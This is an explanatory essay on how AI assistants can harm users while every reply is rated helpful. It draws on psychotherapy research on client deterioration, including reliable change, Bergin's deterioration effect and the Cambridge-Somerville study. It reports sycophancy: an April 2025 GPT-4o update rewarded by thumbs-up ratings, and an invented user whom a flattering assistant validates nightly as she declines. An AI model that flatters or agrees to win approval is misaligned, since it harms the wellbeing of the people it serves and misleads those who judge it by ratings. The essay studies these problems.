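# How AI assistants can harm users while each reply is rated helpful

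## What a helpfulness rating measures and what therapists mean by getting worse

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer people's messages. Companies judge their assistants partly by having users, paid raters and other language models rate single replies or whole conversations. These ratings catch rude answers and obvious mistakes well enough, but they are less suited to detecting harm that builds up over weeks and shows only in how the person is doing. Psychotherapy researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s, when they noticed that some clients left treatment worse than they came and that the average results hid it.

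Dana, an invented user, is in a failing relationship. Every night for two months, once her partner is asleep, she opens an assistant and types out the day's quarrel. The assistant replies kindly and articulately, accepts her account, and guesses at what her partner meant. It also helps her draft messages, most of which she doesn't send. She sincerely gives many of the replies a thumbs-up. By the end of the second month, she sleeps badly, has stopped ringing her sister, and still hasn't had the talk with her partner that she first came to prepare for. Nobody gave her a questionnaire, but if she had filled one in on the first and last nights, it would have shown a clear rise in distress.

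A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. At fifteen turns a night, Dana had about nine hundred turns in total, and she would have rated every reply highly.

### Who rates, and what they can see

Four kinds of rating are in common use. A judgment of a single reply is a per-turn rating, whoever makes it.

| Kind of rating | Who judges | When | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|---|
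| Thumbs up or down | The user | Usually just after reading a reply | The reply, the conversation so far, and their own life up to that moment |
| Side-by-side comparison | A user or a paid rater | On reading two replies to the same message | Both replies and the text before them; a paid rater knows nothing else about the person |
| Session questionnaire | The user | During a session or at its end | The session as they remember it, and their own life that day |
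| Model judge (a language model with a written rubric) | The model | At any time, often in bulk and long afterwards | Whatever text its operator supplies |

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tries it on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a session questionnaire in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic calls it "a simple product satisfaction metric", stores only the rating and does not train on the answers.

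That question is about Claude, and a thumbs-up or a side-by-side choice is about a reply. A rubric can cover the user's wellbeing, and *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that more than 90 physicians helped OpenAI write rubrics for long conversations. But anyone who applies such a rubric to a transcript has to infer the user's state from what the user typed. Dana is the only judge in the table who knows about her sleep and her sister, but she uses the thumbs button to rate the reply, just after being comforted.

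Companies also track users' behaviour, which can likewise make harmful use look helpful. OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also treats people returning daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that the product is useful, and by that measure Dana's sixty consecutive nights would count in its favour.

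### How ratings become training

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so engineers build a stand-in for the judge. They collect pairs of replies with a record of which one a person or a model preferred, and they train a second model, the preference model, to give the preferred reply the higher score. In the usual formulation the chance that a judge picks reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their scores a and b:

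chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher than another has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the preference model's scores until these chances fit the recorded choices. The assistant then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. The score reflects what happened to the user the following month only as far as the judge foresaw it.

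The score from a preference model is one reward among several, and how they are weighted matters a good deal. OpenAI says its reward signals try to cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By OpenAI's early account, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it isn't warranted. The automated tests looked good and users in the small trial liked the model, but a few expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much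 on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The episode shows that a bad model can receive favourable ratings, and OpenAI itself drew that lesson. It is weaker evidence about harm to users, because OpenAI withdrew the model over its behaviour and its account includes no measurements of how users fared.

By 2026 AI companies were training their models on much more than user approval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI trains its models towards this specification and tests them against it. The specification tells models to avoid sycophancy and includes a commitment not to optimise replies for time on the site that does the user no good. On its own test suite for the specification, OpenAI reported overall compliance of 72 percent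 for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic uses its own document, which it calls a constitution, at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on those rankings. In this method, called AI feedback, a model does the judging that a paid rater would otherwise do.

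Written rules can therefore steer an assistant away from replies that users would have liked. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through. An assistant trained that way might have served Dana better, or she might have thought the question through with it every night for two months, since a rule about the content of a reply doesn't limit how often she asks. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation". Memory of past conversations gives it somewhat more information, but only from other things Dana typed.

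### Deterioration, harm and satisfaction

Clinicians have no agreed term for clients getting worse. In *Client Deterioration in Individual Psychotherapy*, Lazar (2017) found "casualties", "negative effects", "side effects", "adverse events" and several more terms in the literature, with overlapping meanings. One researcher had changed his labels from one paper to the next. The most important dispute is whether "deterioration" means any worsening during therapy or only worsening that the therapy caused.

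The broader usage is easier to work with because it separates what a questionnaire can show from what it can't. In that usage, deterioration means that a person's measured state is worse than it was at the start, whatever the reason. Iatrogenic harm is worsening that the help itself caused. Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, trace much the same distinction to the psychotherapy researchers Bruce Wampold and Zac Imel, and add a consequence from earlier work by Sona Dimidjian and Steven Hollon. A client can deteriorate even though the treatment helped, if the condition would have got much worse without it. Treatment can also slow the recovery of a client who improves, if the condition would have cleared up by itself. Dana's relationship was already failing when she started using the assistant, so nobody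 could tell from her two scores alone what effect the assistant had.

Satisfaction is the client's opinion of the help, while an outcome measure, such as a standard symptom questionnaire, records how the client is doing. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* compared the two in 323 outpatients and found that those whose symptoms fell further tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.36 between improvement and satisfaction. That correlation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the patients' rankings, so a patient who got worse could easily be satisfied. Older studies disagree about how common such patients are. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues cite some in which clients with better outcomes were more satisfied, and others in which clients who had deteriorated were as likely to be satisfied as those who had improved or recovered.

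They also describe in detail one such client, L., a man of 60 with a long history of depression. He had thirty sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. After each session he rated his working relationship with the therapist, knowing that she wouldn't see the answers. From the fourth session on, his ratings stayed almost perfect. Over the treatment, his scores for symptoms and for problems with other people both worsened by more than measurement error would explain. His therapist thought he had improved slightly. L. was highly satisfied and attributed his decline to the therapy ending.

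L. is about the closest clinical parallel to Dana, with a favourable rating nearly every week and a worse score at the end. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues chose him from 72 completed cases because he had deteriorated, so his case shows that the pattern can occur but not how often. It is also not a clear case of harm caused by treatment. In the last weeks, L. faced changes at work, feared for his job and worried about his girlfriend's health. The researchers concluded that neither a bad therapeutic relationship nor clumsy therapy explained the decline.

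### Bergin's deterioration effect

Cases like L.'s are hard to see in a trial that reports averages, and for some time psychotherapy research relied almost entirely on averages. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that people in therapy improved no more than people who went without it. The early trials seemed to support him, since treated and untreated groups ended up about equal. In *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments*, Barlow (2010) recalls how strange this seemed given his own training, where supervisors warned students that any session might do grave harm.

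Allen Bergin, an American psychologist, published preliminary data in 1963 and a fuller review in 1966, covering seven studies in which treated and untreated people hadn't differed on average. The untreated people had mostly improved a little, and by similar amounts. The treated people's results ranged, in Bergin's words, "all the way from marked improvement to marked deterioration". He called this the deterioration effect.

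Ten people are enough to show how it works. Suppose that all ten fill in a distress questionnaire before and after, and that five of them have no therapy. Those five improve by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 points. The five in therapy change by these amounts:

- two improve a lot, by 12 and 7 points
- one improves by 2 points
- two get worse, by 3 and 8 points

Each group improved by 10 points in total, an average of 2 points per person. But two people in therapy did far better than anyone in the untreated group, and two others ended worse than they began, while nobody in the untreated group got worse. A reader who compared only the averages would conclude that therapy did nothing.

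Bergin's contemporaries focused on his finding that some treated people did much better than any comparable untreated person, which would mean Eysenck was wrong. Barlow thinks this emphasis obscured the people who had got worse. By 1971 Bergin had 30 studies that found more deterioration among treated patients than in control groups. He had also argued that the worsening was unlikely to be a temporary dip during treatment, since the therapies had lasted from several months to several years. His early data are also relevant to kindly AI assistants. Barlow's instructor had started the class on client-centred therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens and accepts, as the approach least likely to hurt anyone. Yet it was the only approach for which Bergin's 1963 paper had some evidence of clients getting worse.

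The old studies are weak evidence by themselves. As Bergin pointed out, the treated and untreated groups had often differed in severity from the start, and many "untreated" people had found help elsewhere. He had no specific test for a difference in spread, and nobody could later find out who had deteriorated or why.

Later researchers have had better data, and their results are mixed. *Heterogeneity of treatment effects in trials on psychotherapy of depression* pooled 306 randomised trials with 51,853 patients and found 9 percent more variance, a standard measure of spread, in the treated groups. This fits Bergin's pattern, but the difference is much smaller than in the ten-person example, where the treated group's variance is 125 times the other's. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* found the reverse in 11 trials of computer-based treatment for depression, which is closer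 in form to an AI assistant than anything Bergin reviewed. The treated groups had 0.82 times the variance of the controls, with an uncertainty range that just reached 1. *In the Absence of Effects* found that people in internet-based therapy had lower odds of deteriorating than people on a waiting list.

The spread of scores is only an indirect sign of harm. If therapy helps everyone, but some by 1 point and others by 9, the scores spread out even though nobody has been hurt. If it helps the worst-off most, the scores move closer together, even though a few people could have been harmed. Bergin's point about averages still holds, though. *Understanding variability* (Howes and Chapman, 2024) makes it again for modern trials, where a comparison of means can miss important effects and whole subgroups. An average satisfaction score across millions of users has the same weakness and, unlike Bergin's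 averages, doesn't measure how people are doing.

### The question for assistants

When can a person sincerely rate every reply favourably while their score on an outcome measure gets worse over the same period?

The assistant's replies can be rated helpful while Dana gets worse, because the ratings are about the replies and the measure is about her. For this to happen, either the judge must be responding to something other than a reply's later effect on her, such as relief or the sense of being understood, or the judge must be unable to detect that effect at the time, because it is small or slow or depends on all the other nights. To tell whether the assistant caused the decline, we would also need some idea of how Dana would have done without it, which neither she nor anyone reading her transcripts has.

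Much of the evidence on AI doesn't cover individual replies, because researchers often ask people to rate a session or a whole conversation. Someone who rates an hour's conversation highly may have disliked three of the replies in it. Such evidence can show that people approve of their sessions and do badly afterwards. Testing the stricter claim that they would also have rated every reply helpful requires a rating for each reply.

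## How often people get worse in therapy, and how much of it therapy causes

Researchers have reported deterioration rates from zero to more than 40 percent among therapy clients, depending on how large a rise in questionnaire score they count as getting worse, whom they ask and how long they wait. The cutoff has to be larger than the ordinary variation in people's answers. A person who feels much the same on two Mondays may tick "often" on one and "sometimes" on the other, and over dozens of items the differences can add up to several points.

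### The reliable change index

The usual rule comes from Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*. They divide the change in a client's score by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) / standard error of the difference

standard error of the difference = SD × √(2(1 − r))

SD is the standard deviation of clients' scores before treatment, which measures how much the scores differ from one another. The questionnaire's reliability, r, runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no measurement error. A single score has a typical error of SD × √(1 − r). The formula includes a 2 because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Among people who hadn't changed, about 5 percent would have a result that extreme, half in each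 direction.

On a questionnaire where higher scores are worse, with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points. A change counts as reliable if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 8.8 points. A client who goes from 50 to 58 therefore counts as unchanged, while one who goes from 50 to 59 counts as reliably deteriorated.

The OQ-45 is a 45-item questionnaire on distress and functioning that clients fill in before sessions. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. Researchers usually require a change of 14 points, as in *No pain, no gain revisited*, though *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* uses 18, a figure calculated for a clinical population. The right threshold is open to some debate because there is more than one kind of reliability. On the Dutch OQ-45, the agreement among the items is 0.92 to 0.96, while the agreement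 between two sittings by the same people is only about 0.8. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility of the Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation* notes that researchers still disagree about which kind to use in the formula. In the example above, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 raises the threshold from 8.8 points to 12.4.

The rule prevents false alarms much better than it prevents misses. If Dana's OQ-45 score had risen from 60 to 72 over her two months with the assistant, she would have counted as unchanged, although a 12-point rise probably reflects a real decline. The index also doesn't measure whether a change matters in someone's life, so Jacobson and Truax added a second test, whether the client has moved from the troubled range into the ordinary one. Few studies apply this test in reverse to deterioration, because most clients start therapy in the troubled range.

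### Counting the people who got worse

The usual estimate is that 5 to 10 percent of adults get worse in therapy. It appears in a 1995 review by Mohr, who found 42 articles from 1950 to 1994 that mentioned negative outcomes, but criticised the methods of many of them. In *Identifying and Predicting Deterioration During Psychotherapeutic Interventions*, Thorpe (2012) reviewed 28 later studies and found a higher average, 9 to 17 percent.

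Thorpe's 28 studies measured deterioration in different ways, and only 15 used the reliable change index, so their results don't show that therapy has become more dangerous. Three studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder classed everyone whose symptoms fell by less than 35 percent as non-responders. These groups made up 42 to 47 percent of the patients and included people who had stayed the same or improved a little as well as people who had got worse. A study of men in treatment for drug and alcohol problems counted any rise in psychiatric symptoms as deterioration. Several of the studies that used the index found deterioration rates of 5 percent or less. Thorpe also analysed records from an English health service programme for common mental health problems and found that 3.1 percent of clients had deteriorated.

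Australia's Better Access shows how much the deterioration rate within one programme can depend on how it is measured. The programme subsidises sessions with psychologists and other therapists, and about one Australian in twenty had at least one session in 2021. In *Evaluation of Better Access* (2022), Pirkis, Currier and colleagues examined the programme for the government in several ways. In *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing...* (2023), Allison, Looi and colleagues collected the deterioration rates from the evaluation's separate studies.

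| How the evaluators measured change | Whose data | Period | Share who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 23 users | Since starting to see a therapist | None |
| Online survey, from memory | 2,013 users | Their course of care | 3% |
| Questionnaires in clinic records | 86,121 courses of care | First to last questionnaire | 10–20% |
| Questionnaires from two earlier trials | 314 users | 12 months | 22–32% |
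| Questionnaires from two population studies | Users with a mental health need | About 2 to 6 years | 20–40% |

The results were by far the most positive in the survey, which relied on users remembering how they used to feel. In it, 91 percent said their mental health had improved, and 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with their treatment. But only about 7 percent of the people invited filled it in, and most of those were still in treatment. The evaluators acknowledged that people may have found it hard to recall their earlier state and been inclined to say they were better.

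The high rates at the bottom of the table have problems too. The two trials and the two population studies gave out questionnaires on fixed dates, whether or not people were in therapy at the time, and over several years a lot happens to people besides a handful of sessions. Pirkis and colleagues thought it would be "drawing a long bow" to credit the programme with the improvements in the population studies, and the same caution applies to blaming it for the declines.

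The threshold in the clinic records was also low. According to Allison and colleagues, a change counted as significant if its effect size was at least 0.3, which ordinarily means three-tenths of a standard deviation. On the earlier example questionnaire, that is 3 points rather than 8.8, and about a quarter of people who hadn't changed would appear to have got worse by at least that much. So some of the 10 to 20 percent must be noise.

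Across the questionnaire studies, people who started with mild problems were the most likely to deteriorate. This pattern would appear even if therapy did nothing, because someone with a very low distress score has little room to improve, and a score that happens to be unusually low one month tends to be higher the next. Allison and colleagues suggest that treatment for mild symptoms might undermine people's own ways of coping, and that deterioration may partly explain why distress and suicide rates in Australia didn't fall after the programme began in 2006. But they also expect deterioration to be more common among people without treatment, and if so, deterioration among treated people can't have cancelled the programme's benefits.

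A before-and-after study of AI assistants would have the same difficulty, since many of their users are doing reasonably well when they start.

### Comparisons with people who had no therapy

To separate the effect of therapy from the effect of time, researchers randomly assign people to therapy or to a control group, which may receive usual care or be put on a waiting list. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* (Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 such trials with 3,779 participants. Across 38 comparisons, 6 percent of the young people in therapy reliably deteriorated, compared with 13 percent in the control groups. Therapists would have to treat about thirteen young people to prevent one from deteriorating.

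Cuijpers and colleagues estimated the 6 percent figure rather than counting individual patients, because most of the trials had published only averages and standard deviations. They assumed that the scores followed a bell curve and calculated how much of it would lie beyond the threshold. They also assumed a fairly low reliability of 0.75, which sets a high threshold (nearly 14 points if the SD is 10). In tests against published rates, the method has predicted well how many patients improve, but they call their deterioration figure only a "first rough estimate". Only eight of the 40 trials met all four of their quality criteria.

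Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, had better data, the individual records of 3,805 adults with symptoms of depression from 13 trials. The treated participants worked through five to eleven online modules without professional help with the content. Of these, 5.8 percent reliably deteriorated, against 9.1 percent of the controls. Dividing the treated group's odds of deteriorating (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) by the control group's odds gives an odds ratio of 0.62. The uncertainty range was 0.46 to 0.83, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

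Dropout is a more serious worry. About 28 percent of the people in the online programmes never supplied a final score, against 22 percent of the controls. Karyotaki and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically, assuming that people who dropped out had fared much like similar people who stayed. If the missing controls deteriorated at the same 9.1 percent as the other controls, about 17 percent of the people who left the online programmes would have to have reliably deteriorated to erase the difference between the groups. That is nearly three times the rate among those who stayed. It seems unlikely to me that dropout explains the whole difference, but people do sometimes leave because they are getting worse.

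### One in seventeen or one in five

McAleavey (2022) replied in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* that Cuijpers and colleagues had greatly understated the problem. He calculated that 19 percent of the young people in therapy and 36 percent of the controls had truly deteriorated.

He worked only from the published rates. If 54 percent of treated patients improved by more than 1.96 standard errors and 6 percent got worse by more than 1.96, only one bell curve fits. Its average is a 2.23-point improvement and its standard deviation is 2.70, both counted in standard errors of the difference. Part of that spread is measurement error, which has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. Variances add, so he subtracted the error's variance from the total and took the square root:

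√(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.50

The resulting curve of true changes is narrower but has the same average, and 19 percent of it lies on the side of getting worse.

The calculation is correct, but McAleavey both removed the measurement error and included anyone who had got worse at all, not only those who had got worse by a large amount. His curves make it possible to separate the effects of these two changes.

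| Who counts as worse | Therapy | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the threshold, error left in (Cuijpers and colleagues) | 6% | 13% |
| Beyond the threshold, error removed | 5% | 11% |
| By any amount, error left in | 20% | 37% |
| By any amount, error removed (McAleavey) | 19% | 36% |

Removing the error lowers the rates slightly. All of the rise from 6 to 19 percent comes from counting small declines, so the "one in five" in "one in five, not one in 17" measures something different from what Cuijpers and colleagues set out to measure.

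The question is still reasonable, and actual counts suggest that his estimate is about right. Karyotaki and colleagues counted everyone whose score had risen by at least one point and found 26 percent in the online programmes and 35 percent among the controls. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, a trial of a mental health app, reported corresponding figures of 28 and 44 percent for depression after eight weeks. These counts include noise, which McAleavey's figures don't.

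McAleavey argues that any true worsening is serious, because patients shouldn't become more depressed during treatment. But when reliability is estimated from agreement among the questionnaire's items, it accounts only for inconsistent answers within one sitting. Someone who filled in the last questionnaire during a bad week has therefore truly worsened in this technical sense, even if the next week is fine. The 19 percent includes such people, along with others in a slow decline that the usual threshold would miss.

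### How many people therapy made worse

By every one of these counts, fewer people deteriorated with therapy than without it. Therapy could still have harmed some people, because each person was in only one group and nobody can observe how they would have done in the other.

Imagine 100 young people like those in the depression trials, and suppose we could know how each would fare with therapy and without it. Some would reliably deteriorate either way, some only with therapy, some only without it, and the rest in neither case. The ones who deteriorate only with therapy are those it made worse when they would otherwise have been fine, in the sense of not reliably deteriorating. The trials supply two facts about these groups:

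- worse either way + worse only with therapy = 6
- worse either way + worse only without therapy = 13

So the number made worse by therapy is 6 minus the number who would get worse either way. That second number can't be less than 0, which means therapy made at most 6 people worse. It can't be more than 6 either, since everyone in it is among the 6 who deteriorated in therapy, and so the number made worse could be as low as 0. Both extremes fit the trials exactly:

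| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Worse either way | 6 | 0 |
| Worse only with therapy | 0 | 6 |
| Worse only without therapy | 7 | 13 |
| Worse in neither case | 87 | 81 |

For the most harmful case to be true, therapy would have to prevent decline in everyone who was heading for it and cause it in six others, which is hard to believe of any treatment. But it is quite believable that therapy harms two or three people in every hundred, and these rates can't rule that out. With McAleavey's definition, the same reasoning allows for anywhere from 0 to 19 percent of people being harmed.

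The lower limit rises above zero only if more people deteriorate with therapy than without, as happened in a few specific programmes. This can also happen in part of a trial. Suppose half the young people had mild depression, and 8 percent of them deteriorated with therapy and 4 percent without, while in the other half 4 percent deteriorated with therapy and 22 percent without. The overall rates would still be 6 and 13 percent, but therapy would have made at least 4 percent of the mild half worse. Karyotaki and colleagues looked for such groups in their individual records, comparing people by age, education, severity and other characteristics, and found none. But only 276 people in their data had reliably deteriorated, so they could easily have missed a small group.

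The limits also assume that the control group shows how young people would have fared without therapy. *Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* points out that waiting lists and repeated assessments can themselves have unwanted effects. If being kept waiting made some young people worse, 13 percent is too high an estimate of how many would have got worse without therapy. If the real rate were 4 percent, therapy would have made at least 2 percent of patients worse. Twelve of the 40 youth trials used waiting lists, and therapy's advantage in producing improvement was larger in those trials than in trials that compared it with usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues don't give separate deterioration rates for the two kinds of trial.

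Even the upper limit leaves out harm to people who would have deteriorated anyway but got even worse because of therapy, and to people who improved less than they would have without it. If a company ran such a trial on its assistant and found less deterioration among users than among controls, it would have good evidence that the assistant prevented more deterioration than it caused, but it still wouldn't know how many people the assistant had hurt.

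### How seldom trials looked

Researchers could say more about how often people get worse in therapy, and why, if trials had routinely recorded harm. Karyotaki and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, wrote that only about half of psychotherapy trials reported undesirable outcomes, whereas the vast majority of drug trials did. *Recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* describes a review of 151 trial protocols. In 15 of them, researchers stated that they would not record non-serious harms, and in seven, that they would not record serious ones.

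Trials in other fields of medicine also report harms incompletely. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for a widely used standard on reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 trial reports in general medical journals. Most of them mentioned adverse events, but 27 percent gave no information on severe ones, and 48 percent gave none on patients who withdrew because of adverse events. Under the guidance, researchers should report every adverse event, including those the illness may have caused.

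Deterioration should be the easiest harm to report, because a trial that measures depression before and after treatment already has the scores. But in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, a recent review, only three of the depression studies gave deterioration rates, and the numbers were tiny. In one of them, nobody who completed the trial in either group had deteriorated. When the researchers counted everyone with missing data as having deteriorated, the rates became 11 percent with treatment and 0 percent without, a difference of four people. *Mind-body internet and mobile-based interventions for depression and anxiety in adults* covered more than fifty trials. Only 18 of them reported on adverse events, and half of those reported that none had occurred.

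Single trials are also too small to support firm conclusions. Researchers need about 270 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 6 percent versus 13 percent. The youth depression trials averaged 94 participants each, with all groups combined.

Some recent trials report deterioration more fully. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* gives reliable deterioration for each group on three separate measures. Depression worsened in 13 of 100 people in the programme and 22 of 98 on the waiting list, while the numbers for anxiety were closer, at 11 and 14. The researchers in the app trial reported deterioration by two definitions and also asked about suicidal thoughts. After eight weeks, 7.9 percent of the app's users had become more depressed by a clinically important amount, compared with 13 percent of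 the control group. At a later follow-up the rates were nearly equal, at 9 and 10 percent, but by then the researchers had data on adverse events from only 40 percent of the people given the app and 59 percent of the controls.

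## Programmes that people valued and that left them worse off

In the youth depression trials, fewer people deteriorated with therapy than without it. In a few programmes, however, people who received help went on to do worse than similar people who received none. In the best-known of these programmes, most recipients who gave an opinion thought well of the help. The evidence of harm is stronger for some programmes than for others, and researchers didn't always ask recipients what they thought.

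### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, believed that a dependable adult friend could steer a boy away from crime. He had no faith in reformatories, because a study of men who had been through one in Massachusetts found that 80 percent reoffended. In 1935 he began planning an experiment, with $500,000 from a foundation he had set up in his late wife's name. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, call it the first randomised experiment in criminology.

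Cabot's staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville. They took about as many ordinary boys as difficult ones, so that joining wouldn't mark a boy out as a future criminal. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and sorted 650 boys into 325 closely matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. When wartime shortages made the work harder in 1942, the directors dropped 72 pairs and kept 253.

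On average, the counsellors visited twice a month for five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, played games with them, encouraged them to go to church and advised their families. According to *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981), more than half of the boys had tutoring, over a hundred had medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. The control boys received nothing from the study.

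For decades the programme seemed to have made no difference. The gaps in the first three rows of this table are small enough to be due to chance.

| Follow-up | Ages | What researchers counted | With a counsellor | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 14–22 | Boys who had appeared in court, of 325 in each group | 96 | 92 |
| 1956 | 22–30 | Men convicted of a serious crime, of 253 in each group | 107 | 95 |
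| 1956 | 22–30 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 1975–79 | 45–53 | Men with a serious conviction, a death before 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression | 42% | 32% |

Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up as a graduate student, led the 1970s follow-up and located 98 percent of the men. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the men who had been counselled did no better on any outcome and did worse on several. They had more symptoms of alcoholism, more signs of mental illness and more stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure, and they more often found their work unsatisfying.

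The limits from the depression trials apply here too. If 42 percent of the men with counsellors had a bad outcome and 32 percent would have had one without the programme, the programme caused a bad outcome in at least 10 percent of them, and possibly in as many as 42 percent. With groups of this size, the uncertainty range for the 10-point gap is roughly 2 to 18 points, so the true minimum could be quite small.

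McCord also asked the men whether the programme had helped them, and two-thirds of those who answered thought it had. McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, concluded that neither the counsellors nor the people they had counselled were good judges of the programme's effects.

The two percentages alone don't show that any individual man was wrong about the programme. A third of the respondents didn't report that it had helped, and if about a tenth of the group were harmed, the harmed men could all have been in that third. If the respondents were typical, at least 9 percent of the men with counsellors must have both approved of the programme and had a bad outcome, because 67 and 42 add up to 9 more than 100. But some of those men might have had the same outcome without a counsellor. The respondents also weren't fully typical, since men who had died young couldn't fill in a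 questionnaire.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Random assignment left the groups slightly unequal. Welsh and colleagues mention a later check of the original data, which found that the control boys had started out a little better off on 19 of 20 measures. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the larger gaps at baseline, when about 38 percent of the boys with counsellors had no father at home, compared with 32 percent of the controls.

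The 1942 cut could also have biased the comparison. The directors chose which pairs to drop partly by how well the counselled boy cooperated and how much effort the counsellors had already put into him. They dropped his match too, which kept the groups equal in size. But keeping the cooperative boys would make the programme look better than it was, while keeping the boys who had needed the most work would make it look worse.

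One of McCord's findings is weak for a different reason. Among men who had committed one crime, those who had had counsellors were more likely to commit a second. This comparison selects men by what they did after the coin toss, so the toss no longer ensures that the two groups are alike.

In the 2019 paper, Welsh and colleagues traced deaths up to the end of 2017, by which time at least 88 percent of the men had died. Eighteen men with counsellors and 14 controls had died before the age of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 23 pairs only the man with the counsellor had died, and in 13 only the control had. This difference also favours the controls, but it too could be due to chance. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

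That wording is slightly odd, since nobody who died before 35 could have recovered by 90. The results differ because McCord counted deaths before 35, while the later team started counting at 40 and had more complete death records. So few men died early that a handful of deaths can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Two other criminologists, Farrington and Hawkins, suggested that the earlier harmful effects may have been rather weak. The new death records don't affect McCord's findings about drinking and mental illness. In 2022 the team was still tracing the men's crimes into old age.

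### Why mentoring might have harmed the boys

McCord's first explanation was that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them later, and that the resulting disillusionment contributed to their troubles. She tested several explanations against her data and found some support for this one.

She later came to favour the summer camps as the explanation. Counsellors had sent groups of boys to camp, where they spent a lot of time unsupervised, and much of the harm appeared to be among boys who had gone. On this account, the harm came from the boys teaching one another to misbehave rather than from the adult friendship that Cabot had designed.

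However, the counsellors had chosen which boys to send. If they picked the boys who worried them most, those boys would probably have done worse than their matches even without camp, because the matching was based only on what the psychologists knew before the programme started. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged this problem. A direct test would have needed a second coin toss to decide which boys went to camp.

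### An hour of talk after a trauma

Counsellors worked with the Cambridge-Somerville boys for years, whereas a psychological debriefing can take an hour. Soon after an accident, an assault or a disaster, someone asks the victim to describe what happened in detail, encourages them to express their feelings, and explains which reactions are normal. The aim is to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which, for more than a month, people keep reliving an event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. By the 1990s debriefing was widely used, though very few trials had tested it.

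In 1997, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to psychological debriefing or no intervention (*Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*). An assessor who didn't know which patients had been debriefed interviewed 110 of them three and thirteen months later. At thirteen months, 26 percent of the debriefed patients (16 people) had PTSD, compared with 9 percent of the controls (four people).

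If the two groups had been alike at the start, the results would mean that debriefing caused PTSD in at least 17 percent of the patients. But the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns, and their questionnaire scores were already higher before the debriefing. In his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma*, Bisson (2000) looked for the factors that best predicted patients' later symptoms. Patients who had been more depressed at the start or had burns over more of their body did worse, and knowing whether they had been debriefed did not significantly improve the prediction. The burns trial is therefore poor evidence that debriefing harmed patients, though it also gives no sign that debriefing helped them.

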